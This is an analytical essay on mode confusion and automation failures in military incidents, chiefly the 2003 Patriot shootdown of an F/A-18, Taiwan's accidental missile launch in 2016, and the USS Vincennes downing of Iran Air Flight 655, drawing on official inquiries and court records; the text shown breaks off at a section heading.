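The commanders' safety measure of keeping launchers in standby prevented automatic launches, but it also changed the effect of the order to make them ready. Normally a crew gives that order long before a target appears, so it doesn't cause a launch. With launchers in standby, a crew would naturally give it when a threatening track has just appeared. If the system is in automatic mode, the order then causes a launch.

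Under the new arrangement, the order came from the battalion's command post (the Information and Coordination Central), but its effect depended on the engagement mode set at the batteries. An officer at the command post had to remember the state of equipment at another site and that "ready" no longer meant what it had two weeks earlier.

### "Bring your launchers to ready"

The battalion that would shoot down the F/A-18 had been seeing false missile tracks since before the invasion. Riggs was in its operations center in Kuwait when soldiers saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile. An employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door and yelled at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. Raytheon's training system could not reproduce the false tracks, so crews had to learn to recognize them on the job. A battery in Jordan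 had had similar trouble, but nobody passed its experience on to the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

Just after midnight on April 2, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s from the carrier USS Kitty Hawk near Karbala, in central Iraq. According to Central Command's account in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a Patriot battery mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and notified the command post, which also labeled the track a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, did the same and concluded that the missile was heading for it, with each report making the others more believable.

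The second battery was apparently Echo Battery, which Riggs had traveled with. According to Riggs's Army sources, the track did not look like the false ones the soldiers had seen. Several batteries were following it, and the screen showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point at Echo's position.

With seconds left before the predicted impact, the tactical director at the command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director meant only to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode and a qualifying target was on the screen, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it could. Riggs reports that two missiles were launched. An operator could have opened a page of track data showing whether the target was moving at missile or aircraft speed, but the missiles launched before anyone could check.

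According to Hawley, there was no ballistic missile. The PAC-3, the newest Patriot interceptor, turns on its own seeker as it nears its target, then destroys the target by colliding with it. The seeker searched for the nonexistent missile and detected White's aircraft. The consoles then showed that a missile had been destroyed, and the crews celebrated. Hawley doubts they knew they had hit an F/A-18.

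White's wingman was still in the air. On the screens of Alpha Battery, about 100 miles to the south, the symbol for the wingman's aircraft changed from an unknown to a ballistic missile. Riggs's sources say Alpha had orders to launch, but its officers waited to check the flight data and did not fire. They had more time than Echo because they were farther back. The next day, Echo's screen showed 15 missiles at once while the battery was out of contact with the command post. Echo had authority to fire, but its crew held back because they no longer trusted the system.

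### What the director believed

Hawley offers two explanations for the order. The director may not have known that the batteries were in automatic mode, or may have known but forgotten, under pressure, that making the launchers ready would cause a launch.

Not knowing a battery's mode is the simplest form of mode confusion, while forgetting the mode's consequence is closer to the inert knowledge that Sarter and Woods found in student pilots. Displaying each battery's mode at the command post would help a director who didn't know it, but might do little for one who knew the mode and forgot what it implied. That director needs a warning when giving the order, or a system in which a "ready" order can never cause a battery to fire.

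Central Command said instead that the command post ordered the launch of two missiles. If the director meant to fire, there was no mode error. Hawley's version is more convincing on this point because Riggs had reported much the same thing in 2004, almost 13 years before Hawley. Riggs's sources said that the order was to bring the launchers up, which in effect "cocked the gun" for an automated launch. Central Command may have called it a launch order because a launch followed.

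The evidence about the director's state of mind is still limited. Hawley's team read inquiry documents and interviewed people who knew about the events, but the inquiry reports are classified and the director has given no public account. Riggs also found that none of the battalion's electronic data recorders were working, which made an accurate reconstruction nearly impossible.

If Hawley is right about the director's intention, a warning a minute earlier that "ready" would launch the missiles would have led the director to delay the order or have someone check the track first. Mode confusion is therefore the best explanation of why missiles left the launchers before anyone had decided to fire. It explains White's death less well, because the people at the consoles believed that a real missile was about to hit Echo Battery, and the director might well have ordered a launch a few seconds later.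 Alpha's experience suggests that a check could have saved White, but Echo may not have had time to make one.

### Radar interference and overtrust

The operators would have had no target without the false track, which Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference. Ding explains in *Machine Failing* that when Patriot radars were close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile tracks. The operators near Karbala took the agreement among the batteries as confirmation of a missile. If this kind of interference occurred there, the agreement was poor evidence, because the false track came from several radars following one aircraft.

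Interference explains why the crews saw a missile, but it can't fully explain the launch. False tracks had been appearing for weeks, and Echo did not fire on any of the 15 it saw the next day. The track on April 2 was unusually convincing, and the director's order removed the one thing keeping the automatic mode from firing.

Overtrust is Hawley's main explanation of the two shootdowns. In 2004 the commander of the Army's air defense center, Major General Michael Vane, asked how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory read the inquiry documents, conducted interviews and watched Patriot crews train. It blamed the people who had designed the system and prepared the crews to use it more than the crews themselves. The team called the underlying problem "undisciplined automation", in which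 designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to operators without finding out whether the operators can handle it.

Hawley traces the problem back many years. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified targets, but operators' training did not cover this. There were also reports of near misses in automatic mode during the 1991 Gulf War. The Army still came out of that war with great confidence in the system, and then used less experienced crews and trained them less. Hawley had warned about the dangers in an unpublished 1992 paper. After the 2003 shootdowns, a member of the Army's investigating team told him that he had predicted everything that happened.

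The Army's board of inquiry faulted Patriot training for emphasizing "rote drills" over judgment. It concluded that the system was "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

This account fits the Tornado case almost perfectly. It fits the F/A-18 case less well, because by then the commanders distrusted automatic fire enough to put the launchers in standby. If Hawley is right about the "ready" order, the director was also trying to leave a decision to a human. Overtrust helps explain why nobody challenged the track, but rote training may have mattered more. Someone who has learned each command as a drill is poorly prepared for a combination of settings that commanders introduced only days earlier.

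### Should the director have aborted?

The Army's board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not terminating the engagement. It found that there was enough evidence after the launch to justify an abort. Hawley considers this an obvious case of hindsight bias and thinks the reprimand was unwarranted. Central Command announced in December 2004 that it would not discipline anyone.

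The board may have been right that the data were available, since Alpha's officers looked at similar data and held their fire. But to abort, the director had to notice an unexpected launch, doubt a track that several batteries had confirmed, and act on that doubt before the interceptors arrived. A wrong abort would have let a missile, possibly with a chemical warhead, hit American troops. The board's finding concerns the failure to recover from the launch and does not explain why the launch happened.

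### Ding's argument about acquisition

Ding looks for the cause much earlier, in how the Pentagon buys software. Its usual method is the "waterfall" model, in which developers finish requirements, design, programming and testing in that order. Users have little say until testing, when major changes are too expensive. Raytheon won a contract to modernize Patriot's software in 1985 and, according to Ding, followed this model. Problems with identifying friendly aircraft appeared in exercises and tests but remained unsolved.

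Hawley told Ding that an early Patriot interface was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. With such an interface, the system's mode could change without anyone in the crew choosing to change it. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money.

Ding tests this theory against two older ones. According to normal accidents theory, accidents are inevitable in systems whose many parts interact quickly and in complicated ways. Researchers who study high-reliability organizations argue that well-run institutions can largely prevent them. Ding accepts that the false tracks fit normal accidents theory, because they came from an interaction that was hard to predict. But pilots and operators already knew about most of the identification problems, so he argues that a better development process could have caught them.

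He also doubts that more experienced crews would have made much difference, because they had so little time and information. Alpha's restraint is some evidence against this, although Alpha had more time than Echo.

Ding's acquisition argument explains Patriot's poor identification and all-or-none automatic mode better than it explains the F/A-18 launch. Commanders, not contractors, devised the standby measure. They introduced it during the war, within ten days of the Tornado's loss, and even good user testing in the 1980s might not have covered it. Still, a system with more ways to restrain automatic fire would have given them less reason to improvise, so the acquisition argument is mostly compatible with the mode account.

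### What changed after 2003

The first changes came within days. Commanders barred Patriot crews from putting launchers in fully automatic modes and told pilots to use unencrypted IFF, which was more reliable, according to an article in Trench Art that draws on Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war. Hawley writes that the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, went further and took away the units' authority to engage anything without its specific approval, even in self-defense.

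This decision protected friendly aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission to fire. Hawley thinks it effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Patriot did not fire again during the invasion, and luckily there were no more ballistic missiles to stop. The Air Force still held engagement authority when Hawley wrote in 2017.

The British commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every takeoff. He also recommended a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure.

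The Defense Science Board identified three weaknesses behind Patriot's friendly-fire incidents. Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air defense systems also shared too little information, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. Finally, Patriot operated largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack but not a war in which nearly everything in the sky was friendly.

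The board recommended repairing Mode 4, setting up safe return corridors for aircraft and improving the exchange of data. It also wanted changes to software, displays and training to give operators more oversight and control of major system actions. Its full report is classified, but Hawley quotes a recommendation that crews train on "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises." The published summary does not mention the "ready" order, though more operator control would address that problem too.

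The most direct fix for the launcher problem was a feature called Weapon Safe. In Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), Hawley calls standby "not a good solution" for preventing automatic engagements. Weapon Safe holds fire as standby did, but operators must explicitly consent before the system engages a track. A crew can therefore prevent automatic fire without relying on an order whose name suggests only preparation.

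The Army also tested a larger battalion command post, the Fire Coordination Center, which resembles the combat information center on a Navy cruiser. It was meant to move the firing decision from two people in a van to a team with a fuller picture of the airspace, though the team would still have to decide quickly enough to stop a missile.

The Army tested the new center and a major software upgrade in 2006. Hawley's group helped evaluate them and found that friendly-fire incidents, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too common. Crews had completed the scheduled training events without reaching the required level of skill. The Army's evaluators could require a plan to fix faulty equipment before its release, but they could not require one for faulty training.

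Instructors improved the training by adding incidents like those of 2003 and teaching crews to question Patriot's classifications. But by 2017 the Army had not substantially lengthened the training, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Hawley reports that operational tests of new Patriot software still produced incidents like those in Iraq, particularly when events departed from the script and crews faced unfamiliar situations.

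## A live missile fired during practice: Taiwan, 2016

On July 1, 2016, a petty officer on the Taiwanese patrol ship Chin Chiang practiced launching an anti-ship missile while the ship was in port. The console was in combat mode, so the drill launched a real missile, which flew about 75 kilometers and killed a fisherman. This is a much clearer case of mode error than the Patriot incidents of 2003, in which the crews had seen what they took for an incoming missile, because nobody on the Chin Chiang thought there was anything to shoot at.

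The missile was a Hsiung Feng III ("Brave Wind"), a supersonic weapon that Taiwan developed to sink large warships. The 500-ton Chin Chiang carried four, which its crew controlled from a console in the operations room.

### The morning of the inspection

The ship was at Zuoying naval base in Kaohsiung for its annual evaluation, which was due to begin at 8:30 a.m. with an equipment check at the pier. The most detailed account of the preparations is an impeachment document (*彈劾案文*) from the Control Yuan, the branch of Taiwan's government that investigates officials.

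The crew was using simulation devices and safety connectors. A simulation device takes the place of a missile when the crew tests the firing circuit, and it prevents a launch. A safety connector is a plug that carries the launch order from the console to a missile or a simulation device. The ship had two simulation devices and five connectors.

At about 6:20 a.m., Petty Officer Second Class Kao Chia-chun and another sailor installed the simulation devices at missile positions 1 and 2. Chief Petty Officer Chen Ming-hsiu, who was in charge of fire control, then sent for four connectors, enough for the two real missiles as well. Lieutenant Hsu Po-wei, the weapons officer, handed them over. A safety rule hanging on the console prohibited crews from attaching connectors during missile tests unless they were certain they were going to fire.

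Vice Admiral Mei Chia-shu, the navy's chief of staff, told reporters that Chen thought the evaluation required the crew to prepare all four missiles, when it called for a simulated launch of only one. Mei also admitted that the instructions were ambiguous, according to the Taipei Times.

Chen then noticed a fault in the console's display and had the sailor remove all four connectors again. This would have undone the mistake by accident, but the sailor left the connectors in the radar room, where Kao found them and plugged all four back in. The captain phoned another ship to borrow a replacement panel, then left at about 7:55 for a meeting about a different mission. The console was working again by about 8:05.

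Chen tested the firing circuits in combat mode. He told Kao to enter two simulated targets and keep the system ready for the examiners, then went to report to the executive officer and get a drink of water. Kao was alone in the operations room for five to seven minutes and decided to practice the launch procedure. Prosecutors said he pressed "allow launch", "launch missile" and "confirm", according to AFP's *'Missile practice' caused deadly Taiwan misfire* (2016).

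A missile left its launcher at 8:15. It flew for about two minutes, searched for a target on its own and locked on to a Taiwanese fishing boat near the Penghu islands. It went through the boat's superstructure without exploding (The Maritime Executive, *Three Officers Indicted for Deadly Missile Accident*, 2016). It killed the captain, Huang Wen-chung, and injured the three other people on board, including his son. The missile had flown toward China on the 95th anniversary of the Chinese Communist Party, but it never crossed the median line of the Taiwan Strait.

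### Why only one missile launched

Kao's commands went to two missiles. The attack mode Chen had told him to use sends two missiles from one ship to arrive at the same time, and selects them automatically. According to a second Control Yuan document, the investigation report (*調查報告*), the mode selected missiles 1 and 3. Both were on the port launcher, but only missile 1 had a simulation device. The table shows the state of all four positions.

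| Position | Launcher | Connected to | Status on the console | Selected? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Port | Simulation device | Simulation device | Yes | No launch |
| 2 | Starboard | Simulation device | Simulation device | No | None |
| 3 | Port | Real missile | Live, awaiting launch | Yes | Launched |
| 4 | Starboard | Real missile | Live | No | None |

If the system had selected 1 and 2, the same three commands would not have launched a missile. Kao would have finished his practice, and the examiners would have boarded a few minutes later and found two real missiles connected to the console.

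The crew put one simulation device on each side because of the missile drill scheduled at sea later that day. That drill was a different kind of attack, and according to the Control Yuan, one device per side was enough for it. A test of two missiles on the same launcher needed both devices on that launcher, so the hardware was set up for one attack mode while the console was set to another.

### Training mode and combat mode

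The console had two modes. In training mode, a crew could simulate every step of a launch. Combat mode was for firing real missiles, but crews also used it to test the firing circuit with simulation devices attached. Because a sailor could see "combat mode" during a routine test in which nothing could launch, the label was probably less alarming than it sounds.

The written rules were not much clearer. A maintenance card allowed connectors on real missiles when a test required it, but only under supervision and in "test mode", which is not among the console modes the Control Yuan lists. Another procedure required crews to switch from combat to training mode before testing the console together with the missiles.

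The console also returned to its previous mode after a restart, so an operator who assumed that it started in training mode could be wrong without having touched anything. The Control Yuan warned about this feature but did not find that it had caused the launch.

Even in combat mode, a missile could not launch unless a connector was attached. Officers were supposed to control the connectors, and a lieutenant had to hand them over. Changing the mode seems to have had no such protection. Chen could do it at the console, and neither Control Yuan document describes a key, a password or a second person's approval.

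Accounts differ on how the system came to be in combat mode. On the day of the launch, an anonymous defense official told Defense News (2016) that an enlisted sailor had switched it from simulation to combat. According to Central News Agency's *Poor discipline blamed for Navy's July missile accident* (2016), the defense ministry's investigation found that Chen had set combat mode for two of the missiles. The Control Yuan also says Chen set combat mode, but describes it as a setting for the whole console, with each missile's status shown separately. In the trial court's account, reported by the Liberty Times, Chen did not notice that the system was in combat mode.

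The Control Yuan's version, that Chen chose combat mode for the circuit test he had just done, is more convincing because combat mode was a normal choice for such a test. In that case, he knew the mode and failed to change it or to warn Kao before leaving. If he had not noticed the mode, he and Kao were both wrong about the setting, and keeping Chen in the room might not have helped much.

### What Kao believed

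Pressing the three buttons would have been harmless in training mode, so Kao's action fits the definition of a mode error. It also passes the test of whether a warning would have changed the outcome, because he would almost certainly have stopped if someone had told him a minute earlier that the console was in combat mode and missile 3 was live. He had no reason to fire a missile from a pier, and he pressed "cancel" after it launched.

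The evidence of what Kao believed is also more direct than in the Bangalore crash or the F/A-18 shootdown, because he survived and admitted negligence in court. However, the judge said that Chen's sentence was heavier partly because he refused to admit wrongdoing, so a defendant had something to gain by accepting the prosecutors' account, as Kao did. But nobody has suggested that Kao meant to fire.

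Mei offered a slightly different explanation, that Kao "accidentally hit the launch button" while rehearsing. The prosecutors' list of commands makes a slip of the finger unlikely, because Kao pressed three buttons in the right order. The last button was meant to confirm that he intended to launch, but someone practicing a launch procedure will practice the confirmation too.

It is less clear what Kao misunderstood. Prosecutors and the court said he failed to notice the live status of missiles 3 and 4, and the Control Yuan adds that he overlooked combat mode. But he had helped install the two simulation devices and attached all four connectors himself, so he could have worked out that two real missiles were connected. He may have thought the console was in training mode, or he may have known it was in combat mode and assumed the system would select the two positions with simulation devices.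 Both would be mode confusion, but a larger "combat mode" label would help only in the first case.

The console showed missile 3 as a live missile awaiting launch, but Kao carried on. The Control Yuan does not describe how prominent that message was, or how different it looked from the status of a position with a simulation device. A difference of a few characters in a list would be easy to miss, while missing a large red warning would be much harder to explain. In its public findings, the Control Yuan also does not mention any alarm for a launch command about to reach a real missile.

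Chen's actions after the launch removed some of the evidence. When he heard the missile launch, he ordered the connectors removed and returned to the operations room. He copied down the coordinates, then restarted the console in training mode, so anyone who checked it afterward would have seen the mode Kao should have been in.

Fatigue may have contributed. The ship had returned from another assignment at about 7:20 the previous evening, and the crew then washed it down. Kao studied for the evaluation until after midnight and got up at 4:30, after about four hours' sleep. So little sleep makes an overlooked setting more likely, but his fatigue would not have led to any deaths if the system had been in training mode.

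### Discipline and design

The defense ministry blamed poor discipline, meaning the crew had not followed procedures and its superiors had not supervised it. The military disciplined seven people on the day of the accident, including the head of the navy, almost two months before the ministry released its findings. In September 2017 the Kaohsiung District Court convicted three men of causing death by negligence. It sentenced Chen to two years in prison, Kao to 18 months and Hsu to 14 months. Focus Taiwan's *Officer receives reduced sentence in accidental missile launch appeal* (2018) reported that an appeal court later cut Chen's sentence to 21 months and upheld the other two.

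The ministry has a good case. The launch required several violations, and following any one of a few simple rules would probably have prevented it. If Hsu had handed over two connectors instead of four, Kao could have pressed every button on the console without launching anything. The rules were also workable, since navy records for evaluations from 2014 to mid-2016 show that ten of the twelve ships in the class drew only two connectors each time.

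The other two ships, one of them the Chin Chiang, drew four or five. Chen testified that his ship had connected real missiles at this inspection three years in a row. Crew members from the other ship said they had done the same and the examiner had never objected. The examiner denied this and said he always had crews disconnect the real missiles. The Control Yuan believed the sailors, reasoning that the other ship's crew had no motive to invent a serious violation of their own.

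Chen was trying to pass an inspection in the way that had worked before, and the navy had made the correct way harder to find, so "discipline" is a poor description of his mistake. Until 2013 the examiners' scoring sheet specified simulation devices and training mode. A revision dropped both. A later version restored only the devices, and cited a chapter on communications and electronic damage that was unrelated to missile checks. The navy had started fitting the missile to this class of ship in 2010 but still had no drill manual for it.

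The officers were poorly prepared to catch the mistake. Several told the Control Yuan that they did not really understand the missile system and left its operation to petty officers. The navy's commander, Huang Shu-kuang, acknowledged that many officers lacked this knowledge and that the navy relied too heavily on petty officers, who learned from one another like apprentices.

The Control Yuan concluded that the accident was a failure of control across the navy. In February 2018 it impeached nine people, none of whom had stood trial, according to Focus Taiwan's *Control Yuan passes motion to impeach officers for missile firing* (2018). They included the ship's captain and executive officer, the fleet commander and the examiners. The ship should not have been taking the evaluation, because its captain had been in command for less than three months. A staff officer had struck it from the list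 for that reason, but a clerical error put it back.

These failures explain why a real missile was connected and why nobody was watching Kao, but not why a competent sailor pressed "confirm". The console's design matters more for that. The console already distinguished a real missile from a simulation device on its display, but it accepted a practice sequence for both at once. Mei promised that the navy would redesign the system to prevent accidental launches, perhaps with an interlock that blocks a command in the wrong state.

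The known changes are mostly to rules and training. Less than four weeks after the accident, the navy issued a drill for simulated launches, with a rule against using connectors and simulation devices separately. It also made July 1 an annual "Review Day", according to a navy press release from the Ministry of National Defense (2018). Neither the press release nor the Control Yuan's documents describe a redesigned console, so it is unclear whether the navy kept Mei's promise. Following the new rule would have prevented this launch, but the crew had already ignored a similar rule hanging on the console.

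### NORAD, 1979, and USS Saratoga, 1992

On November 9, 1979, warning displays at NORAD, the joint U.S.-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a massive Soviet missile launch. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the U.S. bomber force. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and within minutes decided the alarm was false. The data came from a test scenario that had entered the live warning system. According to early accounts, someone had loaded a training tape, while later accounts attributed the error to a software test. The machine's setup failed because it neither kept test data out of the live system nor labeled it as a test, but communication between people worked well and exposed the error. The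 officers were wrong about the state of the system, but unlike Kao, they had no correct status on the screen to overlook.

In October 1992, a communication failure among the crew of the American aircraft carrier USS Saratoga led it to fire two Sea Sparrow missiles during a NATO exercise in the Aegean Sea. They hit the Turkish destroyer Muavenet, killing five of its crew, including the captain. Officers on the carrier had planned a simulated attack and woke the missile team to carry it out, but some of the team did not know that it was a drill. An operator gave the command "arm and tune", which the team understood as preparation for a real launch. The supervising officers did not realize what the phrase meant and let the drill continue. As with the "ready" order to the Patriot batteries, the people in charge did not see that a routine-sounding command would lead to a launch. But the Saratoga's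 missile operators understood their equipment and correctly believed that they were preparing to fire real missiles. They would have learned nothing new from a clearer mode display, though it might have alerted the officers.

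## USS Vincennes and the reassigned track number, 1988

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The captain chose to fire because he believed the airliner was an attacking F-14 fighter, whereas the Chin Chiang's launch was accidental. During the seven-minute flight, the ship's combat system gave the airliner a new track number, and the old number later referred to a different aircraft. A range setting on the identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment also stayed fixed as the airliner moved. Either could have given the crew accurate information about the wrong aircraft.

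### Seven minutes

Vincennes carried Aegis, the Navy's most advanced air defense system, which combines a long-range radar with computers that manage tracks and missiles. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains the findings of an inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. His team had tapes of the ship's radar data and the buttons operators pressed at many consoles, though not at the captain's.

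That morning, Vincennes and a frigate were exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats. Flight 655 took off for Dubai at 10:17 local time, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Vincennes detected it almost immediately, 47 nautical miles away. American ships had standing orders to label every aircraft coming out of Iran "unknown assumed enemy," and about three minutes later an operator reported an F-14. The airliner stayed inside its 20-mile-wide airway and climbed steadily, but its pilots did not answer the ship's radio warnings. Investigators thought they were probably not listening to the distress frequency.

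Captain Will Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. One of the ship's two main guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots to aim the other threw books and loose equipment off the desks. An officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it. He had permission to fire at 20 miles but waited, because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. Then he heard that it was descending and speeding up. He turned the firing key at 10:24:05, and two missiles hit the airliner 8 miles from the ship, while it was at 13,500 feet and still climbing.

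### One number, two aircraft

Warships share tracks over a data link, so they all need to use the same number for the same object. Dotterway (1992) explains that each ship has its own block of numbers, in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School. Vincennes had 4400 to 4576, and it gave the airliner 4474.

A minute later the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, reported the same airliner over the link as 4131. Aegis matched the two reports to one aircraft, merged them, adopted the Sides's number and sent the other ships a message to drop 4474. This feature was useful because it kept one aircraft from appearing as two. But according to Dotterway, nothing alerted the operators to the merger, which had changed the number people used when they talked to each other about the airliner. Aegis also had an internal number for the airliner that stayed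 the same from detection to impact, but operators could not see it.

At least one crew member noticed the track number change. The tactical information coordinator, who helped manage the air picture, recalled that it happened when the airliner was more than 30 miles away, but it is unclear whether he told anyone.

At 10:21 the British warship HMS Manchester joined the link and reported a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles to the southeast. The aircraft's track number was 4474.

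| Local time | Airliner's number | What 4474 referred to | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 4474 | The airliner | Vincennes opens the track |
| 10:18 | 4131 | Nothing | Aegis merges the two reports and drops 4474 |
| 10:21 | 4131 | A friendly strike aircraft | HMS Manchester reports it over the link |
| 10:22 | 4131 | The same strike aircraft | A console on Vincennes selects 4474 for five seconds |
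| 40 seconds later | 4131 | Nothing | The system drops 4474 again |

Dotterway identifies the second aircraft as an A-6, a Navy attack jet, and says that the destroyer USS Spruance had given it the number. If so, Spruance was using a number from Vincennes's block. In *The Fog of War*, Navy historian Cox (2018) says instead that the Aegis computer reassigned the number.

Rogers told Dotterway that when the airliner was about 20 miles away, he asked, "What is 4474 doing?" An operator could look up a track by rolling a ball to move a marker onto its symbol and pressing a button, or by typing its number on a keypad. Selecting the symbol would have brought up the airliner, whatever its number. By Rogers's account, somebody typed 4474, and the console displayed the A-6's data. He recalled hearing that the contact was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots.

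The airliner was then climbing through about 10,000 feet at 360 knots. If Rogers's memory is right, he got a correct answer about the A-6, but anyone who still knew the airliner as 4474 would have applied it to Flight 655. The two aircraft were close enough in altitude for the answer to sound plausible. The A-6's range of 110 miles would have exposed the mistake at once, but in Dotterway's account the answer did not include a range.

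The tapes establish the changes of number and show that console FC-1 on Vincennes selected 4474 in the same minute that the airliner passed 20 miles. That track was at 11,900 feet and 448 knots, close to what Rogers remembered. But the ship did not record its internal voice circuits, so his memory is the only source for the question and the answer, and he had a personal stake in the explanation (though he called it only one piece of the puzzle). Dotterway had no testimony from the FC-1 operator, so the link between the question and the lookup is inferred from their timing. The inquiry's timeline gives only one altitude for the A-6, so it does not show whether the jet was descending. Cox recounts the whole exchange as fact, but this evidence does not fully support that.

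### The IFF setting that did not follow the target

The F-14 label came from a separate mix-up. Flight 655's transponder answered IFF queries in Mode 3, which civilian and military aircraft both use, with the code 6760 throughout the flight. But the identification supervisor on Vincennes saw a reply in Mode 2, a military mode, with the code 1100. American intelligence had linked that code to Iranian F-14s, so he announced an F-14.

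The supervisor had seen the reply on a unit called the remote control indicator, which displayed replies from a particular range. The operator set that range with a control called a range gate. The gate did not follow a moving target, so the operator had to move it by hand to keep querying the same aircraft. The supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. Its symbol moved toward the ship, but the gate stayed near the airfield.

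The weather that day formed a duct, a layer of air that carries radio signals unusually far. The inquiry concluded that a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas could have answered the query and that the supervisor had attributed its reply to the airliner.

The main Aegis computer, which queried each track once a minute and matched replies to tracks, never recorded a Mode 2 reply from Flight 655, and Airbus had never delivered an airliner with Mode 2 equipment. The source of the reply is less certain. General George Crist, whose command had ordered the inquiry, wrote that nobody could verify the source, though a parked aircraft was "plausible". The inquiry also suggested that operators could have confused Mode 2, code 1100, with Mode 1, code 11, which an Iranian C-130 transport was sending. But the C-130 took off at about the time the missiles launched, several minutes after the F-14 report,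 so its signal is a poor explanation for the original mistake.

The crew had a chance to catch the error. After the Mode 2 report, the tactical information coordinator queried the airliner again and got only a Mode 3 reply, but he kept calling it an F-14. Iranian military aircraft also used Mode 3, so the reply did not rule out a fighter. However, the second query did not return Mode 2, which had been the main evidence for one.

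Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the inquiry and did not think the IFF error was critical. He argued that without it the track would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Crowe may be right about the rules, but the F-14 label mattered more than he allowed. Rogers's superior agreed to the engagement partly because Vincennes had identified an F-14, and Crist wrote that the air defense team was convinced from that moment on. Fogarty recommended that the Navy look for a way to make the gate follow the selected track. He also wanted it to check that operators understood the indicator's modes.

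### Reading a climb from numbers

Rogers and his senior officers sat in front of four large screens, each 42 inches square. These showed the position, course and speed of every track but could not show altitude. An operator had to select a track and read its altitude from a small text display at the console. That display also listed the track's number, identity, course, speed, bearing, range and IFF replies.

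The inquiry's list of what this display contained does not include whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so an operator had to remember one altitude reading and compare it with a later one. This is harder when the ship is firing its guns and the operator also needs the display for other tracks. Rogers did not normally use his own text display, because he thought his operators were better trained to read theirs.

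The crew had correct altitude readings and broadcast them in warnings on the military distress frequency. The ship's recordings of these warnings gave the aircraft's altitude as 4,000 feet at 10:19, 7,000 at 10:21 and 9,000 at 10:22. The operator who handled that frequency later recalled that the aircraft had started to descend between 25 and 20 miles from the ship, although the altitudes he had broadcast showed it climbing.

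The tactical information coordinator called out updates at every pause on the internal circuit. The inquiry found that the altitudes reaching Rogers were correct until the airliner was about 15 miles away, and that the false reports of a descent came in the last 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire. It suggested that the coordinator may have called out only ranges, which listeners took for altitudes, or may have misread his display and swapped the two figures. Ranges called out as "fifteen, fourteen, thirteen" could sound like altitudes in thousands of feet.

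Crowe doubted that the false report of a descent determined the decision to fire, while Crist thought it "may have been pivotal". Rogers listed the reported falling altitude and rising speed among his reasons for firing.

### Stress and the displays

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. Fogarty called in Navy medical experts to explain why the crew's memories differed from the tapes. They suggested that stress had led to "scenario fulfillment," meaning that once the coordinator was convinced he was tracking an F-14, he unconsciously distorted the data to fit.

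The best support for this view comes from Sides. Its crew had less advanced equipment but saw the aircraft climbing, and two of its operators identified it as an airliner. Its captain judged that the aircraft was not a threat. He was not in a gunfight, and the aircraft was not heading for his ship. According to Cox, he did not pass on his assessment because he assumed that Vincennes had a better picture than he did.

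*Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (Roberts, 1992) discusses at length a weakness in the stress explanation, which is that five people at five consoles described a descent. According to Rogers, a medical team that visited the ship thought it "highly implausible" that so many experienced operators would misperceive the data in the same way. Five psychologists later told Congress that stress and complex technology had produced predictable errors of judgment, but they relied on the official reports.

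The operators could have agreed without misreading five displays, however. They shared a voice circuit, and Crowe noted that they may not have reached their conclusions independently. Some of their memories may also date from after the launch. Several recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the airliner passed through about half a minute after the missiles hit it. Hearing one man's mistaken reports and then seeing the aircraft fall could account for much of the agreement. "Scenario fulfillment" by itself explains less, since it comes close to restating that the crew expected an attack and reported one. Dekker and Hollnagel object to this kind of label.

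On Vincennes, the computer had the right altitude, but the officers believed their colleagues instead. Overtrust in automation, which explains the loss of the Tornado well, therefore does not fit this case. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats told the inquiry that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". He could have checked the altitude on the console in front of him.

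Even officials who defended Aegis wanted to change its displays. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens. Crowe visited a mock-up of the system and proposed adding the word "ascending" or "descending", so that a captain would not have to keep looking from one display to another. The Navy later sponsored research into decision aids. It is fair to say that the radar and computers worked as designed, but the design also included displays that left a busy crew to work out from memory whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. This helps explain why nobody corrected the report of a descent, though not why somebody first made it.

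Other critics place more emphasis on the captain's role. Vincennes had crossed into Iranian waters in pursuit of the gunboats, and Cox reports that some officers, including captains of nearby ships, blamed Rogers for getting himself into the situation. This criticism helps explain why he was short of time and attention, but it explains less about what his crew told him.

### Testing the track number account

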